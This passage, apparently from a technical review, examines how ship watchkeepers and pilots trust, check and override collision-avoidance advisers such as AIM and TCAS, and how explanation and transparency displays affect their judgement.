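The Colorado State experiments suggest that asking people whether they trust a system is a poor substitute for counting what they do with its advice, though asking is easier and researchers often do it. At the end of each experiment, the students rated their trust in Caskade on a ten-point scale. In the first, the correlation between trust and acceptance was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for about a fifth (0.45 squared) of the differences in acceptance. In the second, the correlations were 0.59 for students who saw confidence ratings and 0.67 for those who didn't, so trust accounted for about 35% and 45% of the differences.

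People who trusted the adviser more tended to follow it more. These correlations aren't small for a psychology experiment, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Pharmer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. When experimenters changed a system's reliability, trust changed more than twice as much as dependence.

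Watchkeepers' trust in a system doesn't always determine whether they follow its advice. A busy watchkeeper might accept a turn they don't trust because there is no time to work out another, while a less busy one might trust the system but prefer a different turn that is also safe. Raising trust ratings therefore doesn't necessarily change what happens to the ship. Higher acceptance isn't always an improvement either, since watchkeepers may be accepting more wrong advice.

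### Navigators with AIM

The Chalmers trials tested people who knew the real rules and could use normal instruments. Seven of the 19 Swedish participants were final-year students, and the rest included officers, pilots and instructors. None had a negative attitude to decision support beforehand, so they may have been more receptive than the average officer. Three participants at a time commanded ships in the same simulated traffic, so the other ships were also under human control and didn't have to behave as AIM assumed. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes, in calm weather and good visibility.

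Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, compared AIM's first suggestions with plans participants wrote at the start. AIM's main suggestion resembled the plan in 40 of 55 cases (73%), but the two were virtually the same in only 17. In the other 23, the navigator planned the same type of manoeuvre but later, and therefore larger. An officer could reduce this difference in timing by changing AIM's settings.

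The participants may not have made their plans independently of AIM. Weber and colleagues write in one place that the instructor switched AIM on after the participants had completed their plans, but in another they list AIM among the information available for making them. If participants had already seen AIM's suggestions, the 73% overstates how often they would have agreed with AIM without them.

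Weber and colleagues also looked for runs in which AIM changed what a navigator did. They judged this likely in 11 of 29 runs, because the navigator departed from the written plan and did what AIM suggested. In 16 runs the navigator carried out a plan that AIM hadn't suggested, and two runs were inconclusive. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the high agreement at the start, since runs where the plan already matched AIM's suggestion should have been inconclusive. Nobody established which suggestions were right, so the numbers don't show how often navigators accepted right or wrong advice, and the test for a useful human check can't be applied to them.

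Some of the advice contradicted a rule, as it had for the students. In one scenario, a ship was overtaking another while a third approached head-on from about 12 miles away, with land to starboard. AIM's advice to the overtaking ship was to turn to port. Only one participant had considered this, because Rule 14 calls for a turn to starboard in a head-on meeting. AIM's advice to the approaching ship was to turn to starboard, so if both ships had followed the advice, they might have created a new crossing encounter.

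Weber and colleagues think the port turn could still count as good seamanship, because it kept the ship away from land and traffic while the third ship was far off. Most of the navigators seem to have relied on that ship to turn far enough to starboard to give them room to overtake on the port side. Weber and colleagues say this might itself break the COLREGs. Here the navigators had a reason to reject the advice besides preferring to turn to starboard, but it depended on another officer doing what they expected.

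Those expectations were often wrong. Across all the runs, with and without AIM, participants predicted another ship's manoeuvre correctly in 48 of 109 cases, roughly correctly in 19, and wrongly in 42. The mistakes rarely mattered, because a small adjustment was usually enough, and none led to an unsafe situation. In heavier traffic, ships would have less room to adjust, so a wrong prediction would be a more serious reason to doubt a watchkeeper's objection to the advice.

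Other disagreements arose because participants misunderstood AIM's advice. Those on a stand-on vessel expected to hold their course and speed, so they were puzzled that AIM suggested anything. It was suggesting that they hold both for at least 15 minutes and manoeuvre only if the other ships had not kept clear by then. AIM also offered 360-degree turns as emergency options but didn't label them as such, and some participants took them for ordinary recommendations.

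### First impressions

The interviews suggest that navigators' reactions to disagreement depended on whether AIM had agreed with them early on. Aylward and colleagues report that when AIM's suggestions didn't match a navigator's plan early in a scenario, the navigator usually criticised them strongly and soon stopped treating AIM as useful. Some called it potentially dangerous. Navigators whose plans AIM had confirmed early on seemed more tolerant of later mismatches. One said using AIM felt like having a "buddy" on the bridge.

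A watchkeeper can reasonably react more strongly to an adviser's error than to its success. Suppose the watchkeeper thinks the adviser is equally likely to be a good one, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. After one correct recommendation, the chance that it is the good one rises from 50% to 61%. After one clear error instead, it falls to 11%. If the adviser makes one error and has one success, though, their order shouldn't affect the watchkeeper's final opinion.

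Advice that differs from the watchkeeper's plan is weaker evidence against the system than a clear error, because the plan may be wrong or both manoeuvres may be safe. A watchkeeper who dismisses the system after one early mismatch never sees the later suggestions that might have corrected this impression. A watchkeeper reassured by early agreement may check less carefully when a wrong suggestion comes. Agreement in a simple encounter, where almost any competent officer would choose the same turn, is little evidence of how good the advice will be in a difficult one.

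Aylward and colleagues drew this finding from interviews and observation. They didn't control which navigators experienced early mismatches, so those who dismissed AIM may have been more sceptical to begin with or received worse suggestions. A related experiment gives the finding some support. *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation* modelled how far observers trusted an automatic ship's decisions at successive stages of avoiding a collision, and found that trust at one stage affected trust at later ones.

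Some of the navigators appreciated suggestions they hadn't thought of, as long as these respected the COLREGs and kept clear of shallow water. One thought an officer could rely on AIM eight times out of ten, but must not be afraid to say it was wrong. If that estimate were accurate and there were only two turns to choose from, then to do better than always following AIM, an officer would have to be more than four times as likely to reject its advice when it was wrong as when it was right.

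Most of the navigators said they would like to use AIM at sea, and nearly all found it easy to use. But they expected it to be less useful in busy traffic, where they would rather rely on the radar and the view from the window. The students had also followed their adviser less when the problem was harder. The navigators only stated their preference, however, and the simulator scenarios, with three ships each, were too simple to show whether they would act on it.

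## Putting advice in terms a watchkeeper can check

Navigators wanted AIM to explain its suggestions, and there is a good argument that any advisory system for ships should do so:

1. The watchkeeper answers for the manoeuvre, even if a program suggested it.
2. The watchkeeper must therefore be able to reject bad advice.
3. Telling bad advice from good takes a check.
4. If the watchkeeper doesn't share the program's reasons, checking its advice means solving the encounter again and comparing the answers.
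5. There is rarely time for that.

The advice should come with reasons in terms watchkeepers already use, such as the passing distance, the rule that applies and the ship to watch.

A watchkeeper can check advice that comes without reasons, and this is usually quicker than solving the encounter again. A watchkeeper told to turn 30 degrees to starboard can enter that turn as a trial manoeuvre and read the closest point of approach for every tracked ship, without knowing how the program found the turn. The trial would show if the turn leads towards a tracked ship, but not why the program passed over the turn the watchkeeper had in mind. The reason might be a small boat the watchkeeper hasn't noticed. Reasons are therefore most useful when the advice differs from the watchkeeper's own plan.

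### Pilots who obey without a reason

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) used by airline pilots is a good test of the argument because it gives no reasons for its instructions. It is a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have failed to keep two aircraft apart. *Human-Oriented Design* (Abdushkour, 2020) compares it with practice on ships. TCAS warns the pilot of the other aircraft 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 15 to 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", which tells the pilot to climb, descend or stay level. It then monitors the result every second and can issue a further instruction or reverse the first.

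Despite its name, a resolution advisory is something pilots must normally follow. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to do so immediately, even against an instruction from air traffic control, unless it would endanger the aircraft. Under the Authority's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command is still responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. A person can therefore be responsible for a manoeuvre without having to check the reasons for it. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes guidance under which a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

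Even seeing the other aircraft does not justify disobeying a TCAS instruction. Abdushkour points out that the aircraft the crew sees may not be the one TCAS is responding to. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, wants flight manuals to give no weight to a crew's own sighting of traffic where it may contradict the instruction.

This makes sense mainly because the instructions are coordinated. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines coordination as the process by which the TCAS units in the two aircraft communicate to select complementary instructions. If one pilot is told to climb, the other can be told to descend. A pilot who rejects the instruction and does what looks sensible may make the same move as the other aircraft. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an online reference article, describes cases in which an earlier version failed to reverse its instruction while two converging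 aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other. This could happen when one pilot followed air traffic control or their own eyes instead of TCAS.

Pilots obey TCAS much less reliably than the rules suggest. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of the instructions as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the instruction, but pilots were still not following almost a third of the instructions correctly. According to FlightGlobal, compliance with "climb" and "descend" instructions never exceeded 30%. The study did not investigate why, according to its summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, so it can't show whether explaining the instructions would have improved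 compliance.

Measured compliance also depends on how strictly it is counted. In an experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of an instruction's duration, but they complied fully in only 68% of the runs. Changing the traffic display had no significant effect on compliance, whereas a training programme improved it. This is some evidence against assuming that people will follow a system better if it shows them more.

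A bare order also has to be worded well. Many pilots who heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" climbed or descended faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent. The FAA explains that version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off" to make the instruction clearer.

### What ships lack

Abdushkour notes that ships have no system for coordinating their manoeuvres in this way. In the earlier crossing encounter, linked systems could turn both ships the same way and keep them more than 2.5 miles apart, whereas unlinked systems could turn them opposite ways and bring them within 0.35 miles of each other. A similar problem nearly arose in the AIM trials, when AIM's suggestions to two ships could have created a new crossing encounter.

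The COLREGs help ships coordinate by giving each officer an idea of what the other will do. But they leave a lot to judgement, and they don't oblige anyone to obey a machine. An officer who turned onto a shoal because a program recommended it would still have failed to take the precautions that Rule 2 requires. Choosing a manoeuvre is also simpler with TCAS, because it involves only an aircraft's vertical speed, whereas a ship has to stay on the surface with the shoals and the other traffic.

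A watchkeeper, however, usually has minutes where a pilot has seconds. In the earlier example, the watchkeeper had a little under six minutes to check a recommendation. That may not be enough time to work out a busy encounter a second time, but it is enough to check a few specific claims about it.

Abdushkour modelled his collision-avoidance system for ships on TCAS. It is meant for critical situations, and the ships automatically share and acknowledge their decisions. In the last minute or two before a collision, a coordinated order might well be more useful than an explanation. But nearly every vessel, including fishing boats and yachts, would have to carry the equipment before a watchkeeper could assume that the other ship had received a matching order.

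### A trace of the rules applied

A rule-based program can show the rules it used. In 2025, Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, brought this idea from the old expert systems up to date by adding an order of precedence. Their framework takes in symbolic facts about the ships, such as "fishing" or "in channel", and converts each relative bearing into one of 32 sectors. It then works down a list:

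1. immediate danger (Rule 2);
2. ships with a special status, such as those fishing (Rule 18);
3. poor visibility (Rule 19);
4. narrow channels and traffic lanes (Rules 9 and 10);
5. overtaking, head-on and crossing encounters (Rules 13 to 17).

When two duties clash, the framework normally applies the more specific rule, or else follows a court precedent. It then checks the remaining risk and logs every rule that overrode another.

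In one of the paper's three scenarios, a cargo ship has to give way to a tanker crossing from starboard, with a fishing vessel to port and a shoal to starboard. The trace records a duty to the tanker under Rule 15 and a higher-ranking duty to the fishing vessel under Rule 18. The shoal rules out a large turn to starboard, so the ship slows down substantially and turns only slightly. An officer can check this reasoning by looking for the fishing vessel's signals and finding the shoal on the chart. A Master Mariner in Heffernan and O'Mahony's study responded similarly when faced with a fishing fleet and a crossing ship.

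An officer can also use a trace to find legal mistakes, and another of the scenarios seems to contain one. A cargo ship constrained by its draught is heading east along a narrow channel when a ferry approaches from the south, on its starboard side. Rule 15 alone would make the cargo ship give way. The framework lets Rule 18 override Rule 15, so the cargo ship holds its course. But Rules 9 and 18 only require the ferry not to impede the cargo ship. Under Rule 8(f), a ship that others must not impede still has to obey the steering rules once there is a risk of collision, so the cargo ship would have to give way. An officer who knows Rule 8(f) could object to the reasoning in the trace, but might have accepted the advice to hold course if it had come without one.

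The ferry's manoeuvre in this scenario is wrong for a different reason. Verma and colleagues say the ferry turns to starboard and passes astern of the cargo ship, but from the positions and courses they give, an ordinary turn to starboard would take it ahead of the cargo ship. It would have to turn to port or slow down to pass astern. A watchkeeper can't spot this sort of error from a list of rules, because the list doesn't show where the ships will go. It also doesn't show how far to turn or how much to slow down.

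Verma and colleagues assumed perfect sensors and left the rules for restricted visibility to future work, even though their list has a place for Rule 19. They worked through the scenarios themselves and did not test the traces on mariners.

### A map of safe and unsafe courses

The display by Huang and colleagues plots changes of heading along one axis and changes of speed along the other, and colours red every combination that would lead to a collision. An asterisk marks the program's choice, but the display gives no reasons in words. Officers who disagree can pick another point, and an alarm goes off if that point is in the red area.

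In one simulation, own ship was heading north at 10 knots and had to give way to a ship heading southwest at the same speed. The program worked out the geometry but did not apply the COLREGs, so it proposed the smallest safe change, which was a turn to port. An operator who knew the rules could see on the map that this was the wrong way, find a safe area to starboard and choose a point there. The program accepted the new course and did not go back to port.

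However, the map depends on what counts as a collision. Huang and colleagues set the safety distance at 0.2 miles, so a course just outside the red area could bring the ships much closer than most masters would like. A map drawn with a larger distance still wouldn't show whether a course follows the rules. With a one-mile limit, both 30-degree turns in the worked encounter would be in the safe area, although only the turn to starboard avoids crossing ahead of the other ship.

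The map can also change while someone is reading it. It assumes that the other ship will hold its course and speed, so the red area moves if that ship turns. In some of the simulations, small errors at the edge of the area made own ship swing back and forth between two courses. No navigators took part, so the simulations don't show how quickly an officer could read the map in traffic.

Huang and colleagues also propose a measure of how much room to manoeuvre remains, which would help an officer decide how long to keep checking. The measure reaches its limit when the program can't find any safe course. They suggest that an operator could postpone a manoeuvre until then, but a give-way vessel that waited that long would break Rule 16, which calls for early action.

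### Playing the manoeuvre ahead

A program can also simulate its manoeuvre in advance and show it on the chart. Jose and colleagues simulate all the ships five seconds ahead, run the planner again, and repeat until the planner first departs from the route. The officer sees the proposed turn before it is due, with dots along the track spaced farther apart where the ship is moving faster.

Seeing the manoeuvre played ahead is often all the explanation an officer needs. One study participant paid little attention to the written reasons in the first encounter because the track was enough to understand the manoeuvre. Playing the manoeuvre ahead also gives the officer a simple way to test the forecast. If the other ship isn't where its predicted track puts it two minutes later, the recommendation may no longer be sound.

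The track shows what will happen if the predictions are right, but it doesn't show what would happen if the ship manoeuvred differently. An officer who was planning to slow down can see that a turn works without learning whether slowing down would have worked as well.

### Why this turn and not another

An officer in that position wants a contrastive explanation, which gives a reason for choosing one manoeuvre over a named alternative. Jose and colleagues cite research showing that people usually ask for explanations in this form. Their method uses the optimiser described earlier, with its seven cost terms, and works as follows:

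1. The planner finds the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost, which becomes the proposal.
2. The program selects two manoeuvres to compare it with. One keeps to the original route. The other is the cheapest manoeuvre of a particular kind, such as a turn to port, a lower speed or a track closer to the route.
3. For each comparison, it finds the cost terms on which the proposal does better.
4. It picks the term with the largest difference.
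5. It translates that term into something an officer can read and puts it into a prepared sentence. Collision risk becomes a CPA, and the COLREGs cost becomes a rule number. Costs for leaving the planned course or speed become the size of the change.

The display shows the three tracks in different colours on a map, with their courses and speeds in a table and the explanations underneath. In the study, the researchers chose what kind of alternative to show in each encounter.

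There is always at least one term to report if the proposal has a lower total cost than the alternative. If the proposal were no better on any term, its total could not be lower. The following costs, invented for the worked encounter, show how the method picks a reason:

| Cost term | Hold course | 30° to port | 30° to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| COLREGs | 20 | 20 | 0 |
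| Course deviation | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 80 | 32 | 9 |

The planner proposes turning 30 degrees to starboard. Compared with holding course, this turn's penalties are lower by 60 for collision risk and 20 for the COLREGs, so the explanation would be that the CPA is 1.21 miles instead of 0.35. Compared with the turn to port, its penalties are lower by 20 for the COLREGs and 3 for course deviation, so the explanation would cite Rule 15.

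Both explanations are clear enough to check, but they can still mislead, because which difference is largest depends on the designer's weights. If the COLREGs counted for four times as much, the first explanation would give a rule number instead of the CPA, even though the proposed turn and the ships' tracks would be the same.

The reported term might not have decided the turn either. Without the COLREGs term, the totals would be 60, 12 and 9, and the planner would still turn to starboard because that option has the lowest total. But an officer told "Rule 15" would naturally think that the rule had settled the direction of the turn.

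The method also reports only the advantages of the proposal. In the example, the port turn passes 0.69 miles farther off than the starboard turn. This extra distance does not lower the value of the cost function because both turns already keep the ship outside the safe distance. An officer deciding whether to reject the proposal would still want to know the difference. Adding the main advantage of the alternative would make the explanation longer but fairer.

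### Three officers who wanted to talk

Jose and colleagues tried the method on four experienced mariners who held, or had held, certificates for senior deck officers. In sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, the participants watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept or decline the system's manoeuvre. The weather was calm, the system had the exact positions of the other ships, and those ships kept to a straight course. Own ship was a simulated eight-metre boat that could turn quickly, so starting a turn late mattered much less than it would on a large ship.

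| Trial | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

In the third trial, two ships were approaching head-on. Three of the four officers declined the system's proposal because they wanted to communicate with the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke a COLREGs rule. The system could tell them which rule the alternative broke, but they already had a plan for dealing with that. The system's planner could only compare manoeuvres by its own ship, with the others holding course, so it couldn't show the officers whether an agreement with another ship was a good idea.

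They may have been wrong to want to use radio, given the British advice against using it to avoid collisions. But their refusal doesn't show that they misunderstood the explanation, which may have helped them see exactly where they disagreed. The alternative helped at least one participant accept the proposal in this trial.

In the questionnaire, the officers said the explanations helped them understand the system's reasoning and that they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or decline the advice. The display lacked much of what they normally get from an ARPA, an ECDIS or a camera. Their answers also suggested a higher workload, although one participant thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

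Three of the four participants wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One said the system didn't need to show slower speeds because officers rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Participants also asked for alternatives with different CPAs and TCPAs. They disagreed about when the explanations should appear, and Jose and colleagues suggest providing them on request.

The study had four participants, too few to show how officers in general would respond. It had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations led to better decisions. Jose and colleagues also warn that the participants may have liked the explanations partly for their novelty. Larger trials of displays that reveal a system's reasoning give better evidence about performance.

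### Attention and values in learned policies

A learned policy has no list of rules or cost terms to translate, so Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, looked for something else to display. They trained an actor network, which sets the rudder, together with a critic network, which estimates the long-run value, Q, of each rudder command. They split the critic to give separate values for reaching the destination and for avoiding the other ships.

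To find what a command is for, they subtract the value of keeping the rudder straight:

priority = Q(situation, chosen rudder) − Q(situation, rudder straight)

In one simulated run, the ship turned right after 600 seconds, which raised the value for avoiding collisions. At 750 seconds it turned left, which raised the value for reaching the destination and lowered the value for avoiding collisions. An officer could read the second turn as the ship returning to its route.

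The second display colours each nearby ship by its attention, the weight the actor network gives it. The weights always add up to one, so a lone ship gets all the attention even if it is harmless. In Yoshioka and Hashimoto's simulation, an overtaking ship received almost all of the attention after the danger had passed. They therefore multiply the attention by the critic's estimate of danger, so that a harmless ship gets a low score.

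Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that the priorities might not match the policy's actual aim, and that attention alone doesn't reveal that aim either. In one run, the priorities and the combined score followed a similar trend at around 600 seconds but differed between 200 and 500 seconds. An officer watching both displays during those five minutes would have had no way of telling which to believe. They left evaluation by experts to future work.

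Neither display can give a rule number, because the reward used to train the policy covers distance to other ships and progress towards the destination but has no term for the COLREGs. The displays might show an officer which ship the policy is reacting to, which would help if the policy has overlooked another. The officer would still have to work out whether the turn obeys the rules.

### Asking the system questions

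Several of these problems arise because the designer has to guess what the officer will ask. Jose and colleagues suggest conversational AI as a possible solution. An officer could ask "Why not slow down?", and the program could find the manoeuvre it ranks best at a lower speed and compare it with the proposal. This would suit the three officers who wanted to choose their own alternatives.

A conversation also takes time, and a busy watchkeeper may not know what to ask. An officer who hasn't noticed a fishing boat, for example, won't ask whether the turn clears it. If a language model composes the answer, it could also produce a fluent, seamanlike reason for a turn without using the planner's results. The answer would be safer if the program filled in the distances and rule numbers from those results and flagged anything the planner had not taken into account, such as an agreement by radio.

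### Real reasons and plausible ones

Some explanations come from the calculation that chose the manoeuvre, and others are only plausible accounts of it. Either kind can be produced after the choice is made. Jose and colleagues call their method post-hoc because it runs after the planner has found a solution, but it uses costs that the planner worked out while choosing. The reason it reports is therefore a real part of the calculation, though not always the decisive one.

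The displays for the learned policy are harder to classify. The attention weights are part of the actor's calculation, but a watchkeeper can't tell from a high weight whether the ship is a danger. The critic's values are easier to interpret, but the critic doesn't set the rudder. It helped train the actor, and the two may not agree in every encounter. In Waltz and Okhrin's policy, by contrast, the values determine the action.

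A designer could also attach a rule trace to an optimiser. When the optimiser chose a turn to starboard, a second program would look up the encounter and print "Rule 15". The officer would see the same words as in a genuine trace, but the optimiser might have chosen the turn only because of how its designer weighted port turns, as in the earlier example. Engineers can test for this by removing the supposed reason and running the planner again. If it chooses the same manoeuvre, that reason alone didn't decide it.

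Watchkeepers can't run such a test during an encounter, but they may not need to for a single decision. They can check a claim about the ships, such as "This turn passes 1.2 miles astern", by trial manoeuvre, whatever its source. "The system turned because of Rule 15" is a claim about the program, and they have no way to check it from the bridge. If it is false, it causes harm later, when the officer relies on it to predict what the system will do in the next encounter.

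### One recommendation in three wordings

The same recommendation for the worked encounter could be a bare order, a cost score or a reason that the watchkeeper can check:

| Form | Wording | What the watchkeeper can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bare order | "Turn to starboard, steer 030°." | Follow it, or test the turn with a trial manoeuvre |
| Cost score | "030° costs 9, 330° costs 32, 000° costs 80." | See which course the program prefers |
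| Checkable reason | "Turn to starboard, steer 030°. Ship bearing 048° is crossing from starboard, so give way (Rule 15). CPA 1.2 miles, passing astern. If you hold course: 0.35 miles, passing ahead. At 330°: 1.9 miles, passing ahead. Assumes the other ship keeps 270° at 12 knots. Depth not checked." | Compare each claim with the radar, the rules and the chart |

The cost score contains more information than the order, but nothing on the bridge measures cost. A watchkeeper who sees scores of 9 and 32 learns that the program rates one turn much better, but not whether it has the right speed for the other ship.

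The watchkeeper can find that mistake easily with the longest version. If the radar shows the other ship making 14 knots, the watchkeeper knows that the passing distances are wrong and can recalculate the turn. The starboard turn would still be good, with a CPA of about 1.5 miles. The message also shows that the port turn passes farther off, so an officer who prefers that turn can see that the objection is to crossing ahead. Because the program hasn't checked the depth, the message includes a note to check it on the chart.

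The full advice takes longer to read, so the order comes first. A watchkeeper who had already planned the same turn would need to check only the course and the closest point of approach (CPA), while one who had planned something else would need to read the rest.

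## Whether seeing the machine's reasoning improves judgement

Reasons that watchkeepers can check take longer to read than a bare order, so they are worth showing only if they lead to better decisions. Jose and colleagues couldn't tell whether explanations improved decisions, because all four of their officers saw them. Other researchers in Norway have tested how navigators judge an automatic system that shows at least some of its plans or reasoning.

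These trials measured different things, which are easy to confuse. Navigators may like a display, understand the system better because of it, accept its advice more often, or catch more of its errors. Suppose a system proposes a turn to starboard for a crossing ship but hasn't detected a fishing boat in the way. A watchkeeper could enjoy using the display, explain correctly why the system proposed the turn, agree to it and hit the boat. Only catching the error would prevent the accident. But a watchkeeper who caught errors by rejecting nearly all of the system's advice would be little help either.

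### Situation awareness

Researchers usually measure understanding as situation awareness. According to the definition quoted by Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, this means perceiving what is nearby, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen soon. The engineer Mica Endsley's model treats these as three levels. Someone supervising a collision-avoidance system needs all three for the traffic and for the system, as in the crossing encounter worked through earlier:

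| Level | Awareness of the traffic | Awareness of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | A ship bearing 048° is heading west at 12 knots | The system has detected it and proposes steering 030° |
| 2. Comprehension | The ship is crossing from starboard, so own ship must give way | The system has classified the encounter as a crossing |
| 3. Projection | On the present course, own ship will pass 0.35 miles ahead of it | The system will pass astern and then return to the route |

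A display can improve understanding of the system without improving awareness of the surrounding traffic. A navigator may know exactly what the system will do next but not have noticed that the other ship has started to turn.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests awareness directly. The experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the screens and asks questions with known answers, such as where the nearest ship is. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe one in which a more transparent display improved SAGAT scores but had no detectable effect on SART ratings. They suggest that SART may mostly measure people's confidence in their awareness.

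### From a task analysis to a display

For the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), Van de Merwe first used the COLREGs, along with observations and interviews with 11 navigators, to list what a supervisor needs to know. Showing all of this information at once would probably overload people, so Van de Merwe and colleagues divided it into layers. They started with the system's decision and worked backwards, because they assumed a supervisor first wants to know whether the system can avoid the collision at all.

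- **Decisions and planned actions.** The radar screen shows the planned track and the letters "GW" if the ship intends to give way, with its current and next course and speed alongside.
- **Reasoning.** The ship on a collision course appears in red, and any other ship that matters to the manoeuvre in orange. Labels give the type of encounter, and a marking around own ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre.
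- **Inputs.** Every detected ship has a green circle, and a table gives the state of the sensors.

Only the input layer would expose a missed fishing boat, because the watchkeeper could see a boat outside that had no circle on the screen. It also comes last in this order, so a designer who wanted an uncluttered display would probably leave it out first.

A navy-certified navigator created 70 traffic situations for the test, and two other navigators checked them for realism. In the complex ones, obstacles ruled out some of own ship's manoeuvres. But own ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel at a time, and never had to give way to one ship while standing on for another. Van de Merwe and colleagues also left out bad weather and technical failures. These limits kept the situations controllable, but excluded many of the encounters in which a watchkeeper would have most reason to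 doubt the machine.

### Thirty-four navigators and four levels of transparency

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 34 navigators had to interpret what an automatic collision and grounding avoidance system was showing them. The experiment used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity, and four levels of transparency that varied how much the navigators saw of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

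| Measure | Effect of more transparency | Effect of more complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Improved | Worsened |
| Mental workload | No increase | Worsened |
| Time to understand the system's decisions and plans | Longer when the display showed reasoning | Longer |

Complex traffic generally made the navigators' awareness worse, but the most useful result is that transparency cancelled this effect at level 2, which here meant comprehending the system's reasoning. An explanation should help most in complex traffic, since in a simple crossing a navigator can usually guess the system's reason from the turn.

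The extra reading time is a drawback, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful with transparency when time is critical. How much it matters depends on the encounter. In the earlier example of two ships closing at 17 knots, half a minute of extra reading before a 30-degree turn would reduce the passing distance by about 100 metres. The delay matters little to a watchkeeper with six minutes to check the advice, but it would use up half the time of one who had only a minute. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that adjusts what it explains, and when, based on an estimate of the operator's current state.

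The navigators' task was to interpret the system, so the experiment is good evidence that transparency improves understanding. According to the summary of van de Merwe's thesis in the University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024), transparency also makes it easier to decide whether to intervene. That is plausible, because someone who misreads a plan can't judge it properly. But a navigator can describe a bad plan accurately and still think it is good. To show that transparency improves interventions, researchers would have to include bad plans in a trial and count how many people stopped them.

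### A suggested route and a minute to judge it

A smaller trial did include bad plans. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, tested seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea. They told the students to imagine supervising eight ships from a centre on shore. When a ship needed attention, the student went to a full-mission bridge simulator with a radar, two electronic charts and a 120-degree view outside. The student then had at least 60 seconds before a manoeuvre had to begin.

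One of the charts showed the suggested route as a dotted red line, with no explanation. The autopilot followed this route unless the student intervened. The students didn't know that an experienced navigator, not a program, had drawn the routes beforehand. Each student completed eight scenarios, and in four of them the suggested route was worse than it could have been but would not have caused a collision.

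Afterwards the students marked their opinions on scales that the researchers converted to percentages:

| Question | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of using the system | 74% | 59–88% |
| Accuracy of the system | 60% | 20–88% |
| Trustworthiness of the system | 58% | 32–71% |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44% | 16–75% |
| Ease of understanding how it reached its suggestions | 59% | 21–78% |
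| Understanding of how it built its picture of the traffic | 40% | 11–69% |
| Importance of understanding its reasoning | 87% | 65–100% |

All seven students thought such a system would be helpful, even if they didn't necessarily agree with its suggestions. Two said none of the suggestions had been misleading, although half were poor.

In the individual scores, students who found the system easier to understand also tended to rate it as more accurate (a correlation of 0.89). Yet all the students had seen the same eight suggestions, so the system was equally accurate for each of them. Seven students are too few to establish much, but the pattern suggests that feeling able to follow a system can make it seem better than it is.

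A line on a chart can also be misread. In one scenario two ships were approaching from starboard, and the students thought the system's route turned to port and passed ahead of both. It actually passed behind the first ship, then turned to port to leave more room for the second. To see this from a fixed line, a student had to work out where each ship would be when own ship reached each bend. All seven students asked for a way to run the encounter forward, four wanted to know which COLREGs the system had applied, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account.

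### Layers that show what happens next

In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations to support navigators' situation awareness. They tested the layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators, measured situation awareness with SAGAT and asked participants how satisfied they were.

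The participants preferred the layers that supported level 3, which show how the encounter will develop. This agrees with the earlier students' wish for a forward simulation. But awareness did not improve equally across the three levels, and Madsen and colleagues also noticed that participants tended towards passive decision-making. They conclude that designers have to balance the amount of information against what people can take in.

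A supervisor who leaves a sound manoeuvre alone is doing the job well, so passivity is a bad sign only if the system is wrong. Madsen (2024), in *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, lists refraining from intervention when necessary among the aims of the design. In the same slides, Madsen reports better performance with the layers and calls the system's projection the most important part. But a smooth animation of a successful pass may discourage people from asking whether the other ship will do what the animation assumes, because a projection based on the wrong speed looks just as convincing as a correct one.

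Watchkeepers may also be passive partly because it is hard to do anything else. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, points out that transparency has limited effect when people have no means of control. Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, likewise want alternative decisions to be easy to carry out. A watchkeeper who doubts the machine's planned turn may let it go ahead if programming another would take a minute.

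### Evidence from outside shipping

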